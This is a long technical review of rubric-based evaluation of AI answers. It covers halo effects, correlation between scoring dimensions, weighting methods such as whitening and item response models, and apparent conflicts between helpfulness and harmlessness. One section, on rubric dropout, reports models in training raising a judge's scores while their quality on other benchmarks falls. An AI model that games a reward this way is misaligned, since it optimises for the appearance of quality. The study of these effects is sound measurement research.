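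Smoother totals are weaker evidence of independent judgments than they look. If paragraphing is scored from 0 to 2 and vocabulary from 0 to 6, even a rater who relies entirely on a general impression can't give both the same number for every student, so the totals would be smoother anyway. The new rubric also had different criteria, which could have affected the totals too. Still, the study shows that a rubric's design can change the pattern of scores even when the raters and students stay the same. HelpSteer has the same kind of grid as the old rubric, with all five attributes scored from 0 to 4.

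The new rubric's reliability index was slightly lower, at 0.94 instead of 0.96. Humphry and Heldsinger warn against reading this as a loss, because a tendency to repeat the same score inflates reliability.

### Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer

The HelpSteer datasets contain some of the best-known human ratings of AI answers on separate dimensions. The table shows how strongly each dimension correlated with overall helpfulness in the 2023 and 2024 versions. It also shows how well annotators agreed in the final 2024 data, where 1 is perfect agreement.

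| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 | Agreement between annotators, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

These answers came from models far behind today's best, so the figures describe only the raters and answers of those years. A high correlation is reasonable here, since helpfulness is the overall judgment that the attributes were supposed to explain, but 0.94 is high enough that annotators may have been giving one judgment rather than two. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the correctness labels partly reflect something other than correctness.

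In the 2023 data, Wang and colleagues found that the four attributes together accounted for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.8525, accounts for 72.7%. Adding the other three attributes improves the prediction by only about 0.3 percentage points, even though coherence by itself correlates with helpfulness at 0.63. This is possible only if the correctness and coherence scores also correlate strongly with each other, at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Each answer got all its scores from a single annotator, so a halo effect may have contributed to that correlation, but so may weak answers that were both wrong and incoherent.

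The 2024 data offer a way to look for shared errors. Noise in two scores limits how strongly they can correlate:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

Here *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and *ρ*<sub>2</sub> are the reliabilities of the two scores, and the formula assumes that their errors are independent. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.79 between annotators for both correctness and helpfulness. The average of three such ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If correctness and helpfulness were the same quality and the errors were independent, the two scores would correlate at only about 0.92, but the reported correlation is 0.94.

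The calculation is rough because the agreement index only approximates a reliability coefficient, but it suggests that an annotator who overrated an answer's correctness tended to overrate its helpfulness too. A halo effect would cause this, but so would overlooking a false statement, which would raise both scores.

Verbosity is the clearest case of a separate dimension. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.06, and noise can't explain this because annotators agreed reasonably well about verbosity. The correlation had previously been 0.26, and Wang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that length influenced annotators less. But the average answer had also tripled in length, from about 500 to 1,500 characters, and more detail may help very short answers but not longer ones. Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it can also be near zero if both very short and very long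 answers are bad.

### Does a separate score add information?

Two dimensions can be different in principle and still not deserve separate scores in practice. Shelby Haberman, a statistician at the Educational Testing Service, proposed a test in *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008). A score for one part of an exam is worth reporting only if it predicts a person's true ability in that part better than the total score does. This holds when

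$$\rho_s > r^2\rho_t$$

where *ρ<sub>s</sub>* is the reliability of the part score, *ρ<sub>t</sub>* is the reliability of the total, and *r* is the correlation between the true values of the part and the total.

The total score can predict a part's true value better than the part score does, because the total averages many judgments and so contains less noise. Suppose the total has a reliability of 0.9 and the part score has a reliability of 0.6. If the true values of the total and the part correlate at 0.95, the total predicts 0.95² × 0.9 = 81% of the variation in the part's true value, compared with 60% for the part score. If they correlate at only 0.7, the total predicts 44%, less than the part score does, so the part score adds information.

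The test can be hard to pass, as the study of Korean essays shows. Agreement in that study was 0.82 for the total score and 0.23 for natural phrasing. If these figures count as reliabilities, the phrasing score passes only if true phrasing quality correlates with true overall quality below √(0.23/0.82), or 0.53. Above that limit, the total score is a better guide to how natural an essay's phrasing is than the phrasing score itself. For creativity of content, where agreement was 0.41, the limit is 0.71.

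Haberman's test doesn't distinguish a halo effect from a real correlation between dimensions, because both make a part score easier to predict from the total. It also doesn't test validity, since a reliable count of bullet points would pass easily if it was only weakly correlated with the total.

### Why studies of model judges disagree

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found almost no separation between dimensions on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. Four model judges gave verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict. Most pairs of dimensions had a rank correlation above 0.93.

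The meaning of that figure depends on what the researchers ranked, which they don't specify. If they ranked single answers, it suggests the judges could hardly tell the criteria apart. If they ranked models by their average scores, it is unremarkable, because the models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4, and OPT-125M is likely to be worst on nearly every criterion.

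Two criteria that correlate weakly across single answers can correlate almost perfectly across models' average scores. Suppose 10% of the variance in each criterion's scores comes from general differences between models and the other 90% is specific to the answer and the criterion. The two criteria then correlate at 0.10 across single answers. Averaging each model's scores over 500 answers shrinks the specific part of the variance from 0.9 to 0.0018, so the models' averages correlate at 0.1/0.1018, or 0.98.

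The correlations are probably across models, because correlations across single judgments would be hard to reconcile with the study's other main result. Feuer and colleagues tested how well the five criteria explained the overall verdict in single judgments. The criteria left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B, and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. If DeepSeek-R1-32B had given each answer five nearly identical scores, its overall verdict would have been almost unrelated to all of them. Across models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance in the final rankings.

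Feuer and colleagues take the unexplained variance as evidence that judges don't follow their rubric, but some of it arises because the instructions told the judge to decide how much each criterion mattered for the particular task, while the analysis fitted one formula to all tasks. The program also failed to extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores in these tests and recorded ties instead, which could have weakened the measured relationship. The 26% figure is close to the 27% that the four attributes left unexplained in HelpSteer's human ratings. DeepSeek's unexplained variance is too high to excuse with such comparisons, but all four judges are now old models.

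The rubric also linked some criteria by definition. Its instructions included the line "short answers typically score higher on correctness", and the wording for conciseness was almost the same. A judge that followed these instructions would give correlated scores on the two criteria even without a halo effect.

Two other studies found almost no correlation between dimensions. In *DeanLLM*, Qian and colleagues compared ratings by three human coders with ratings by a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on human labels. Several dimensions correlated positively in the human ratings, but most correlations in the model's ratings were close to zero. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to a halo effect. They consider the lack of correlation in the model's ratings an advantage because encouraging feedback then can't hide a factual error.

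But the people rated a sample of 200 pieces of feedback, and the model rated a different sample of 2,000. The model also gave nearly everything high marks for content, with average scores for the ten AI tutors ranging from 91 to 99 out of 100. Scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with other scores. On the content dimensions, the model's agreement with the human labels was only 0.32, on an index where 0 means chance agreement. Some of the apparent independence in the model's ratings may therefore come from rating error.

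In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had five model judges score 86 business reports about gaming laptops. The judges scored structure, coherence, conciseness, actionability, root cause analysis and strategic depth, using a separate prompt for each. The correlations between these dimensions ranged from −0.16 to 0.21. Agachan and colleagues conclude that the dimensions capture distinct signals.

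Here too, the scores had little room to vary. On actionability, 98% of the reports scored at least 4.9 out of 5. The judges also agreed little with one another, with agreement of 0.08 to 0.17 for the three writing dimensions combined. If agreement is 0.15, the average of five judges' scores has a reliability of about 0.47, which would lower a true correlation of 0.6 between two dimensions to an observed 0.28.

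How much the answers varied in quality could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Feuer and colleagues compared models of very different ability, which raises the correlations between dimensions. Agachan and colleagues compared similar reports on one kind of product, all by strong models, which lowers them. The same judge could therefore produce either result without any change in its ability to tell conciseness from coherence.

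### Does halo affect models more than people?

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a preregistered audit, tried to remove real quality from the correlations before comparing models with people. Twelve model judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on its five official competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's general quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty, then subtracted the predictions and correlated the remainders across competencies. If judges that score an essay higher than predicted on one competency tend to do so on the others too, the remainders correlate, which suggests halo.

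This leftover correlation averaged 0.26 for the model judges and 0.15 for the trained human raters in the planned comparison, who had scored two sets of English essays. The difference narrowly met the criterion, fixed in advance, for concluding that the models showed more halo.

The comparison mixed different essays, languages and scoring scales, so Sunkavalli then had eleven of the judges score the same English essays as the human raters and fitted one statistical model to everyone. The result reversed:

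| Raters | First set of essays | Second set of essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, fitted alone | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Human raters, fitted with the judges | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| Model judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The human scores are the same in the first two rows, but the estimate of each essay's quality differs because it depends on whose scores go into it. When only people supply the scores, an impression they share counts as the essay's quality. Adding eleven models to the two people probably moves the estimate toward the models' scores, so a person who rates an essay higher than the models do appears to show a halo effect on every trait.

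Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and notes that a failed prediction might not have prompted the extra check. The uncorrected correlations don't resolve it either. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the model judges on the Portuguese essays and from 0.54 to 0.74 for the human raters on the English ones. Sunkavalli attributes most of them to real links between writing skills.

A separate experiment on the Portuguese essays gives better evidence that scoring competencies together causes some of the halo. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in its own request instead of all five together, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so real links between skills can't explain the fall. Some of the remaining correlation may also be halo, since a judge still reads the whole essay each time.

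Scoring criteria separately doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch cite halo as a reason for judging criteria one at a time, but they reached the same main conclusions when the same language models judged whole rubrics. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from the language models' in 8 of 27 comparisons when the models judged criteria separately and in 7 of 27 when they judged whole rubrics. These comparisons measure agreement with human labels, not correlations between criteria, so separate scoring may still reduce halo.

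### The trouble with Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items ranks whatever the rater is scoring. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation of *r̄*, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

Alpha rises with the correlation between items, so it suits reflective measures, whose items are all meant to reflect the same trait. When alpha is calculated across the dimensions of a rubric, it can also rise because of halo, where a rater's overall impression influences the score on each dimension. For example, five dimensions with an average correlation of 0.4 have an alpha of 0.77. If raters stop distinguishing between the dimensions and the average correlation rises to 0.8, alpha rises to 0.95.

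*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that alpha can also reveal little about the judge. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, and controlled which items each answer met, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and got 4.7% of the items wrong. The version of alpha for yes-or-no items was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

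A perfect judge would also have had an alpha of 0.52, so that figure should not be read as the judge's reliability. The two values matched partly by luck. Independent errors at the judge's rate would have lowered alpha to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered within questions and answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved alpha from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

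This weakens one of the measures that Feuer and colleagues used. They calculated alpha for each criterion by treating the benchmark's questions as items, and found values of about 0.9 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. High values are easy to get when the models being compared differ as much as OPT-125M and GPT-4. Zhu accepts that comparisons between the four judges avoid this problem because all four used the same benchmark. Even so, the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate, because clustered errors can raise alpha.

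### Changing one quality at a time

A more direct test is to change one quality of an answer, keep the others fixed and see which scores change. This follows from the definition of validity in Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), which Humphry and Heldsinger adopt. Under that definition, differences in the quality must cause differences in the score. Correlations between scores on ordinary answers can't show this, because those answers differ in many qualities at once.

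To separate correctness from clarity, a researcher could write four versions of each answer: correct and clear, correct and muddled, wrong and clear, and wrong and muddled. Making an answer wrong might mean changing one number. Making it muddled might mean reordering sentences and replacing names with vague pronouns, without changing any claim. Each rater would see only one version, so that nobody could work out the purpose by comparing them. The invented results below show the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 4, for two raters:

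| Change to the answer | Rater A, correctness | Rater A, clarity | Rater B, correctness | Rater B, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number made wrong | −2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Wording muddled, same claims | −0.1 | −1.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Rater A can tell the qualities apart. If A's scores for correctness and clarity still correlate across ordinary answers, that is probably because correct answers tend to be clear. Rater B shows a halo effect, lowering the clarity score by 1.2 points when only a number has changed. Repeating the test with the criteria scored together and then separately would show how much of the halo effect depends on the scoring procedure. Using both people and models as raters would avoid the calibration problem in Sunkavalli's audit.

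Existing studies come close to parts of this design. Humphry and Heldsinger describe an experiment by Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) in which mechanical features of student writing influenced raters more than content did, even when the raters used a rubric. Zhu's answers contained known combinations of checklist items, so the judge's errors could be identified exactly. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing items but rejected only 0.1% of those present. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports how small edits to medical answers changed the total reward. Reporting the effect on each criterion separately would have tested whether the criteria measure different things.

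The edits need checking because a change meant for one quality can affect another. A wrong number inserted to reduce accuracy, for example, may contradict a later sentence and make the answer less coherent. Independent readers should confirm that only the intended quality has changed, and scoring a harmless paraphrase can show how much scores move when quality stays the same. Some qualities are also hard to change alone. Adding missing information makes an answer longer, so the researcher would also need a version lengthened by the same amount of irrelevant text to tell whether a higher score reflects completeness or length.

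## Does a weighted sum count the same quality twice?

A weighted sum counts a quality twice if two of its criteria mean the same thing. A strong correlation between two scores is a reason to check for this, but it isn't proof, because criteria can rise and fall together for three different reasons:

- They have the same meaning. "Recommends urgent care" and "Tells the person to seek emergency help" reward one piece of advice twice. Only this is double counting in the decision analyst's sense.
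- They are different qualities that tend to occur together, such as correctness and clarity. A reader benefits from each.
- One is a prerequisite of the other. An answer can't explain why a dose is safe without giving a dose. If it leaves out the dose, it fails both criteria, but the explanation is still worth something beyond the dose itself.

To decide whether to merge two criteria, *PReMISE* uses a test that also separates these cases: whether an answer could meet one criterion without the other. If an answer can't meet either one alone, the two criteria mean the same thing. If one is a prerequisite for the other, an answer can meet the prerequisite alone, but not the criterion that depends on it. If the two qualities merely occur together, an answer could have either one without the other, even if that rarely happens.

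The size of the correlation between two criteria doesn't show whether a weighted sum counts the same quality twice. If 80% of answers give a dose and 60% both give and explain it, verdicts on "gives a dose" and "gives and explains a dose" correlate at 0.61 because the second criterion includes the first. Correctness and clarity could easily correlate as strongly, even though they are different qualities.

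### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight is its share of the rubric's points. Its effective weight is its share of the variance of the total score *T*:

$$e_i=\frac{w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)},\qquad T=\sum_j w_j s_j$$

Both kinds of weight add up to 1, but effective weights depend on the answers as well as the rubric. A criterion that every answer meets has an effective weight of zero, however many points it carries, because it can't affect the ranking.

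*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that in training, 52% to 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer to the same prompt, depending on the dataset and model. In a plain sum, the remaining criteria determine which answers the training favors.

Correlation also changes effective weights. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, each with a variance of 1. Two of them correlate at 0.94, as correctness and helpfulness did in HelpSteer2, and the third is uncorrelated with both. The variance of the total is 3 + 2 × 0.94 = 4.88. The pair contributes 2 + 2 × 0.94 = 3.88 of this, or about 80%, although its nominal weight is 67%.

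Whether 80% is too much depends on what the two criteria mean. If both describe the same quality, the rubric covers only two qualities, and the pair should have 50% of the weight. Listing that quality twice raises its nominal weight to 67%, and the correlation between the two criteria raises its effective weight to 80%.

If the two are different qualities and readers value all three equally, 67% is the right nominal weight for the pair. The pair's share is then 80% because answers with one of the two qualities usually have the other. Lowering the pair's weights to reduce that share would undervalue both qualities.

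### Splitting a quality raises its weight

A quality can get too much weight even if no two criteria overlap. *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) reports that people give an attribute more total weight when it is divided into parts. For example, someone might give clarity 30 points out of 100 as a single criterion, but 15 points each to sentence structure, organization and word choice if it is split into those three. Clarity would then have 45 points, although the person's preferences hadn't changed.

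Decision analysts call this splitting bias. In rubrics with a fixed value for each label, such as those of Gunjal and colleagues, it happens automatically, because splitting one essential criterion into three essential criteria triples its total weight. A designer can prevent this by choosing a weight for clarity as a whole and then dividing it among the parts.

### Recursive rubric decomposition

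Some methods split criteria on purpose. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe a method from Meta called recursive rubric decomposition:

1. A language model reads a prompt and eight sample answers, then writes criteria.
2. If more than two of the sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones that distinguish the answers better.
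3. One filter discards criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a strong model's. In another, a language model discards criteria that substantially overlap with others.
4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The method then sets weights to limit the influence of correlated criteria. The reasoning starts from a bound on how often the weighted sum picks the worse of two answers:

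$$P(\text{error})\le\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

Here *μ* lists how strongly each criterion's verdict favors the better answer on average, and *Σ* is the covariance of the criteria's errors. If *m* equally weighted and equally informative criteria have errors that all correlate at *ρ*, they are worth as much as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent criteria. Twenty such criteria whose errors correlate at 0.3 are therefore worth about three independent ones.

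These weights measure how much evidence a verdict provides about which answer is better, whereas a decision analyst's weights measure how much a quality is worth. With evidence weights, the danger is counting the same error twice.

The best weights depend on *μ*, which is unknown without labels showing which answers are better. Shen and colleagues instead use "whitened" weights, proportional to *Σ*<sup>−1/2</sup>**1**, where **1** is a list of ones. This is equivalent to making the scores uncorrelated and then weighting them equally.

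In the three-criterion example, whitening reduces the weight of each correlated criterion to 0.72 times that of the third, and the pair's share of the variance falls from 80% to 67%. If the pair measures a single quality, 67% is still too much. Whitening removes the effect of the correlation but not the extra nominal weight from the duplicate, so the method also needs its redundancy filter.

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 answer pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with one correct answer in each pair, and on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4o as both the rubric writer and the judge, the accuracies were:

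| Rubric | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined, weights assigned by a model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Refined, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Better criteria account for most of the improvement. On JudgeBench, whitening scored 3.3 points (about 12 pairs) higher than equal weights, but only 0.9 points (about three pairs) higher than model-assigned weights. The three methods rank in the same order on the larger set of human preferences, so whitening's advantage over equal weights is probably real.

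The choice of sample answers mattered more. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, instead of from both GPT-4o and Gemini, accuracy with whitened weights fell to 62.3%. The ablations didn't test the redundancy filter separately, so it isn't clear how much removing duplicates helped.

### When correlation is the signal

If the criteria correlate because they all measure the quality that matters, removing the correlation would discard the main signal. Whitening can't avoid this loss. The error bound uses the covariance of the criteria's errors, but Shen and colleagues estimate *Σ* from unlabeled scores, which also correlate because better answers meet more criteria.

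Suppose the two criteria that correlate at 0.94 each correlate with overall quality at 0.97 and have independent errors, while the third criterion is pure noise. With equal weights, the total correlates with quality at 0.88. Whitening lowers this to 0.80 because it gives the noise more weight.

Suppose all three criteria correlate with quality at only 0.5, and the pair also shares an error such as the halo effect. If the third criterion's errors are independent of theirs, whitening raises the total's correlation with quality, but only from 0.62 to 0.63. In these two invented cases, whitening does more harm when the pair's correlation reflects quality than good when it reflects shared error.

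Shen and colleagues recommend whitening for tasks where the signal is spread over many criteria, and model-assigned weights for tasks where one criterion dominates. But a signal spread over many criteria can also be the main reason those criteria correlate.

Yazdani and colleagues provide evidence that a shared quality explains most of the dependence between criteria. They use item response theory, which was developed for tests and estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In their version, an answer of quality *z* meets criterion *j* with probability

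$$P(\text{met})=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where *b<sub>j</sub>* is the criterion's difficulty, *a<sub>j</sub>* is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts *a<sub>j</sub>* and *b<sub>j</sub>* from the text of the prompt and criterion. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts, after an adjustment that pulls extreme values toward the average. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore get different rewards.

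The model assumes that verdicts are independent once *z* is known. When Yazdani and colleagues checked this, *z* explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the remaining redundancy was between similarly worded criteria, as a designer would expect. However, *z* may also include a halo effect.

The method suits rubrics whose criteria all reflect one quality, and Yazdani and colleagues limit it to those. In a rubric that combines separate qualities, the model could give a safety criterion little influence merely because safe answers aren't especially good in other ways. Whitening would tend to do the opposite and give such a criterion more weight. The three-criterion example shows how far the possible treatments differ:

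| Treatment | Pair's share of the variance | Makes sense if |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 80% | All three are different qualities of equal value |
| Whitened weights | 67% | The pair correlates because of shared errors |
| Merging the pair | 50% | The pair is one quality written twice |
| One-quality model | Nearly 100% | Only the pair measures the quality that matters |

The correlations are the same in every row, so they can't tell a designer which treatment to choose.

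Training results don't clearly favor the item response model either. Using it instead of a plain weighted sum raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points for one small model, but the differences for two others were −0.2 and 0.1 points.

### Changing only the weights

Shen and colleagues' comparison of rubrics doesn't show whether whitening helps with other sets of criteria. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the weights while keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. Whitening didn't consistently improve accuracy, which fell from 73.2% to 72.2% with one judge and rose from 73.0% to 73.3% with another. But the weights it replaced were unequal, because a model had rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5.

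Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, also kept criteria and verdicts fixed, but included equal weights in the comparison. Whitened weights beat equal weights on all six of their benchmarks. The average accuracies were:

| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0% |
| Numbers assigned by a model | 73.2% |
| Importance labels assigned by a model | 74.5% |
| Whitened | 74.7% |
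| Pairwise comparisons of importance | 75.7% |

This largely reconciles the two studies. Whitening works better than equal weights but only about as well as sensible importance ratings, so it adds little to a rubric that already has them.

The last row is importance-aware weighting, the method that *Not All Criteria Matter* proposes. A model compares two criteria at a time, in both orders, to judge which matters more for the prompt. A preference counts only if the answer is the same both times. The method then calculates weights from the table of comparisons, using a technique Thomas Saaty published in 1977, and repeats the comparisons if they are too inconsistent. The researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each benchmark, which may have slightly inflated its results.

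Comparing the importance of criteria doesn't remove duplicates. The paper gives the example of a question about longer hours. One answer explains the benefits and drawbacks, while a less informative answer makes a recommendation that meets three overlapping criteria, so it wins under equal weights. If the comparisons gave a criterion about drawbacks twice the weight of each overlapping criterion, the three together would still outweigh it by 3 to 2. When two criteria overlap, the model may also answer that neither matters more, which leaves both in the total.

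A judge can also make effective weights unequal. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. If two criteria have equal nominal weights but gains of 0.9 and 0.3, meeting the first raises the total three times as much, on average, as meeting the second.

The obvious remedy, rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, can make the rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, with Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups that the total ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. One reason is that the judge often can't clearly assess a criterion with a small gain, and dividing by that gain magnifies the errors in the criterion's scores.

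Unequal gains can help or hurt a particular comparison. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer, but 86.4% when it favored the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit how far one criterion can separate two answers, instead of equalizing the gains. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets, so these percentages measure how well the total score reproduces that count. If the rubric contains duplicate criteria, the correct ranking also counts the same quality twice.

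### The case for keeping duplicates

Repetition may be a sign of importance. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), Fu, Yang and colleagues have a model write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. They remove a criterion only if its wording exactly matches another's. They argue that if several roles independently produce similar criteria, merging those criteria could give the quality they share too little influence.

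In a test of this, a model merged overlapping criteria, and accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on one benchmark and by 8 to 15 on another. But the same step also deleted criteria that conflicted with each other, so the loss may have had little to do with removing duplicates.

Another of their experiments suggests that variety matters more than repetition. The researchers had a small model write five rubrics without roles and pooled them in the same way. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 40.9% with a single rubric, 45.1% with the five pooled rubrics, and 55.1% with the five roles. If the benefit came mainly from repeated criteria, pooling five rubrics without roles should have come closer to 55.1%.

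The argument also depends on the roles being independent. Agreement between five people with different jobs would be good evidence that a requirement matters, but one model prompted in five roles may list clear language each time because it tends to do so in any role.

A designer who takes repetition as evidence of importance could merge the duplicates and give the merged criterion their combined weight. That would keep the emphasis and make it visible in the rubric, where others could question it. It would also separate the effect of merging criteria from the effect of reducing their total weight, which the experiment by Fu and colleagues doesn't do.

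### Duplicates during training

A duplicated criterion gives a model in training an especially stable target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make such targets less reliable by omitting a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step. They score all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stay comparable.

Models were trained on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger judge scored their answers to questions from other benchmarks. When training used all the criteria at each step, an 8-billion-parameter model's science score peaked at 67.5% and later averaged 50.4%, while the training judge's scores kept rising. When about half of the criteria were left out at each step, the later average was 57.4%.

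Duplicates weaken this protection because one copy can stay in the reward when another drops out. If a requirement appears in three criteria and each has an independent 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups similarly worded criteria and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement drops out 50% of the time. Block dropout raised the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

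Block dropout prevents the model from relying on the same shortcut at every step, but it doesn't correct the balance between qualities. A duplicated quality still has its extra weight whenever its block is present, so over many steps it keeps roughly the same influence.

*Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most between answers. These criteria already tend to have large effective weights, and POW3R makes those weights larger. On HealthBench-Hard, the model trained with POW3R scored 27.0% under the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for the model trained the ordinary way.

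Yazdani and colleagues found the opposite with a different model. Training with POW3R raised the share of criteria met by about 0.9 points compared with a plain sum. But they measured success on the same kinds of rubrics that they used in training, whereas *Rubric Dropout* used other benchmarks and a stronger judge. POW3R may therefore make a model better at meeting familiar criteria without improving its answers.

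## Which conflicts between dimensions are real, and which does the rubric create?

Two dimensions really conflict if no available response does well on both. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two answers to a request for a US senator's home address. The scores came from reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. An answer that gave an address got 9.6 for helpfulness and −30.3 for harmlessness, while a refusal got −0.5 and 15.1.

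This conflict is real only if the user needs the senator's home address, because no answer can both supply it and protect the senator's privacy. If the user just wants to write to the senator, an answer with the office address would do well on both dimensions. "Available" should cover any answer that someone could write, even one the current model never produces, because otherwise every weakness of a model would count as a conflict between values.

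A rubric, or the data behind it, can make two dimensions seem to conflict in four ways:

- Definitions: one dimension rewards a feature that the other penalizes. If detail means more specifics and conciseness means fewer words, every added sentence raises one score and lowers the other. If they mean including what the reader needs and leaving out the rest, one answer can do both.
- Labels: raters judge the two qualities on different prompts or under different instructions.
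- Unbalanced lists: a rubric has many criteria for things to include and few for things to avoid. Training then produces long answers, as if completeness required length.
- Selection: someone looks only at responses that have already passed a test of overall quality.

### How selection creates a trade-off

Selection can produce a trade-off between two unrelated qualities. Suppose raters score helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 4, and all 25 combinations of scores are equally common, so the correlation is zero. A developer then keeps only the responses whose two scores add up to at least 5. Ten combinations pass:

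| Harmlessness | Helpfulness scores that pass | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |

Among the responses that pass, the correlation is −0.5 because a response with a low score on one quality passes only if its other score is high, which excludes responses that are poor on both. The conflict isn't real, since the response that scores 4 on both qualities also passes.

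Whole models could show the same pattern. Companies have little reason to release a model that is both unhelpful and unsafe, so a comparison of released models might show a trade-off between helpfulness and safety even if the two were unrelated among all the models companies trained.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness as separate tasks

The best-known evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict comes from labels that raters gave in separate tasks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), crowdworkers chatted with an Anthropic model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The first round produced 44,000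 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues then trained preference models, which predict the reply that a rater would favor, on different mixtures of the two sets. A model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so each model usually favored the reply that raters had judged worse on the other goal. Bai and colleagues took this as evidence that the two goals are anti-correlated.

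But the two tasks differed in their prompts as well as in the quality judged. A reply that does what the user asks will usually win in the helpfulness task and lose in the other, where the user is asking for something harmful. A preference model trained on one task's data sees few requests for which this rule reverses. A chatbot that helped with ordinary requests and politely declined dangerous ones could satisfy the raters in both tasks. The worse-than-chance results therefore show that a rule learned on one kind of prompt fails on the other, not that any prompt lacked a good reply.

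Results from the mixtures fit this explanation. Preference models trained on both sets, especially large ones, could do well on both. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models may be better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

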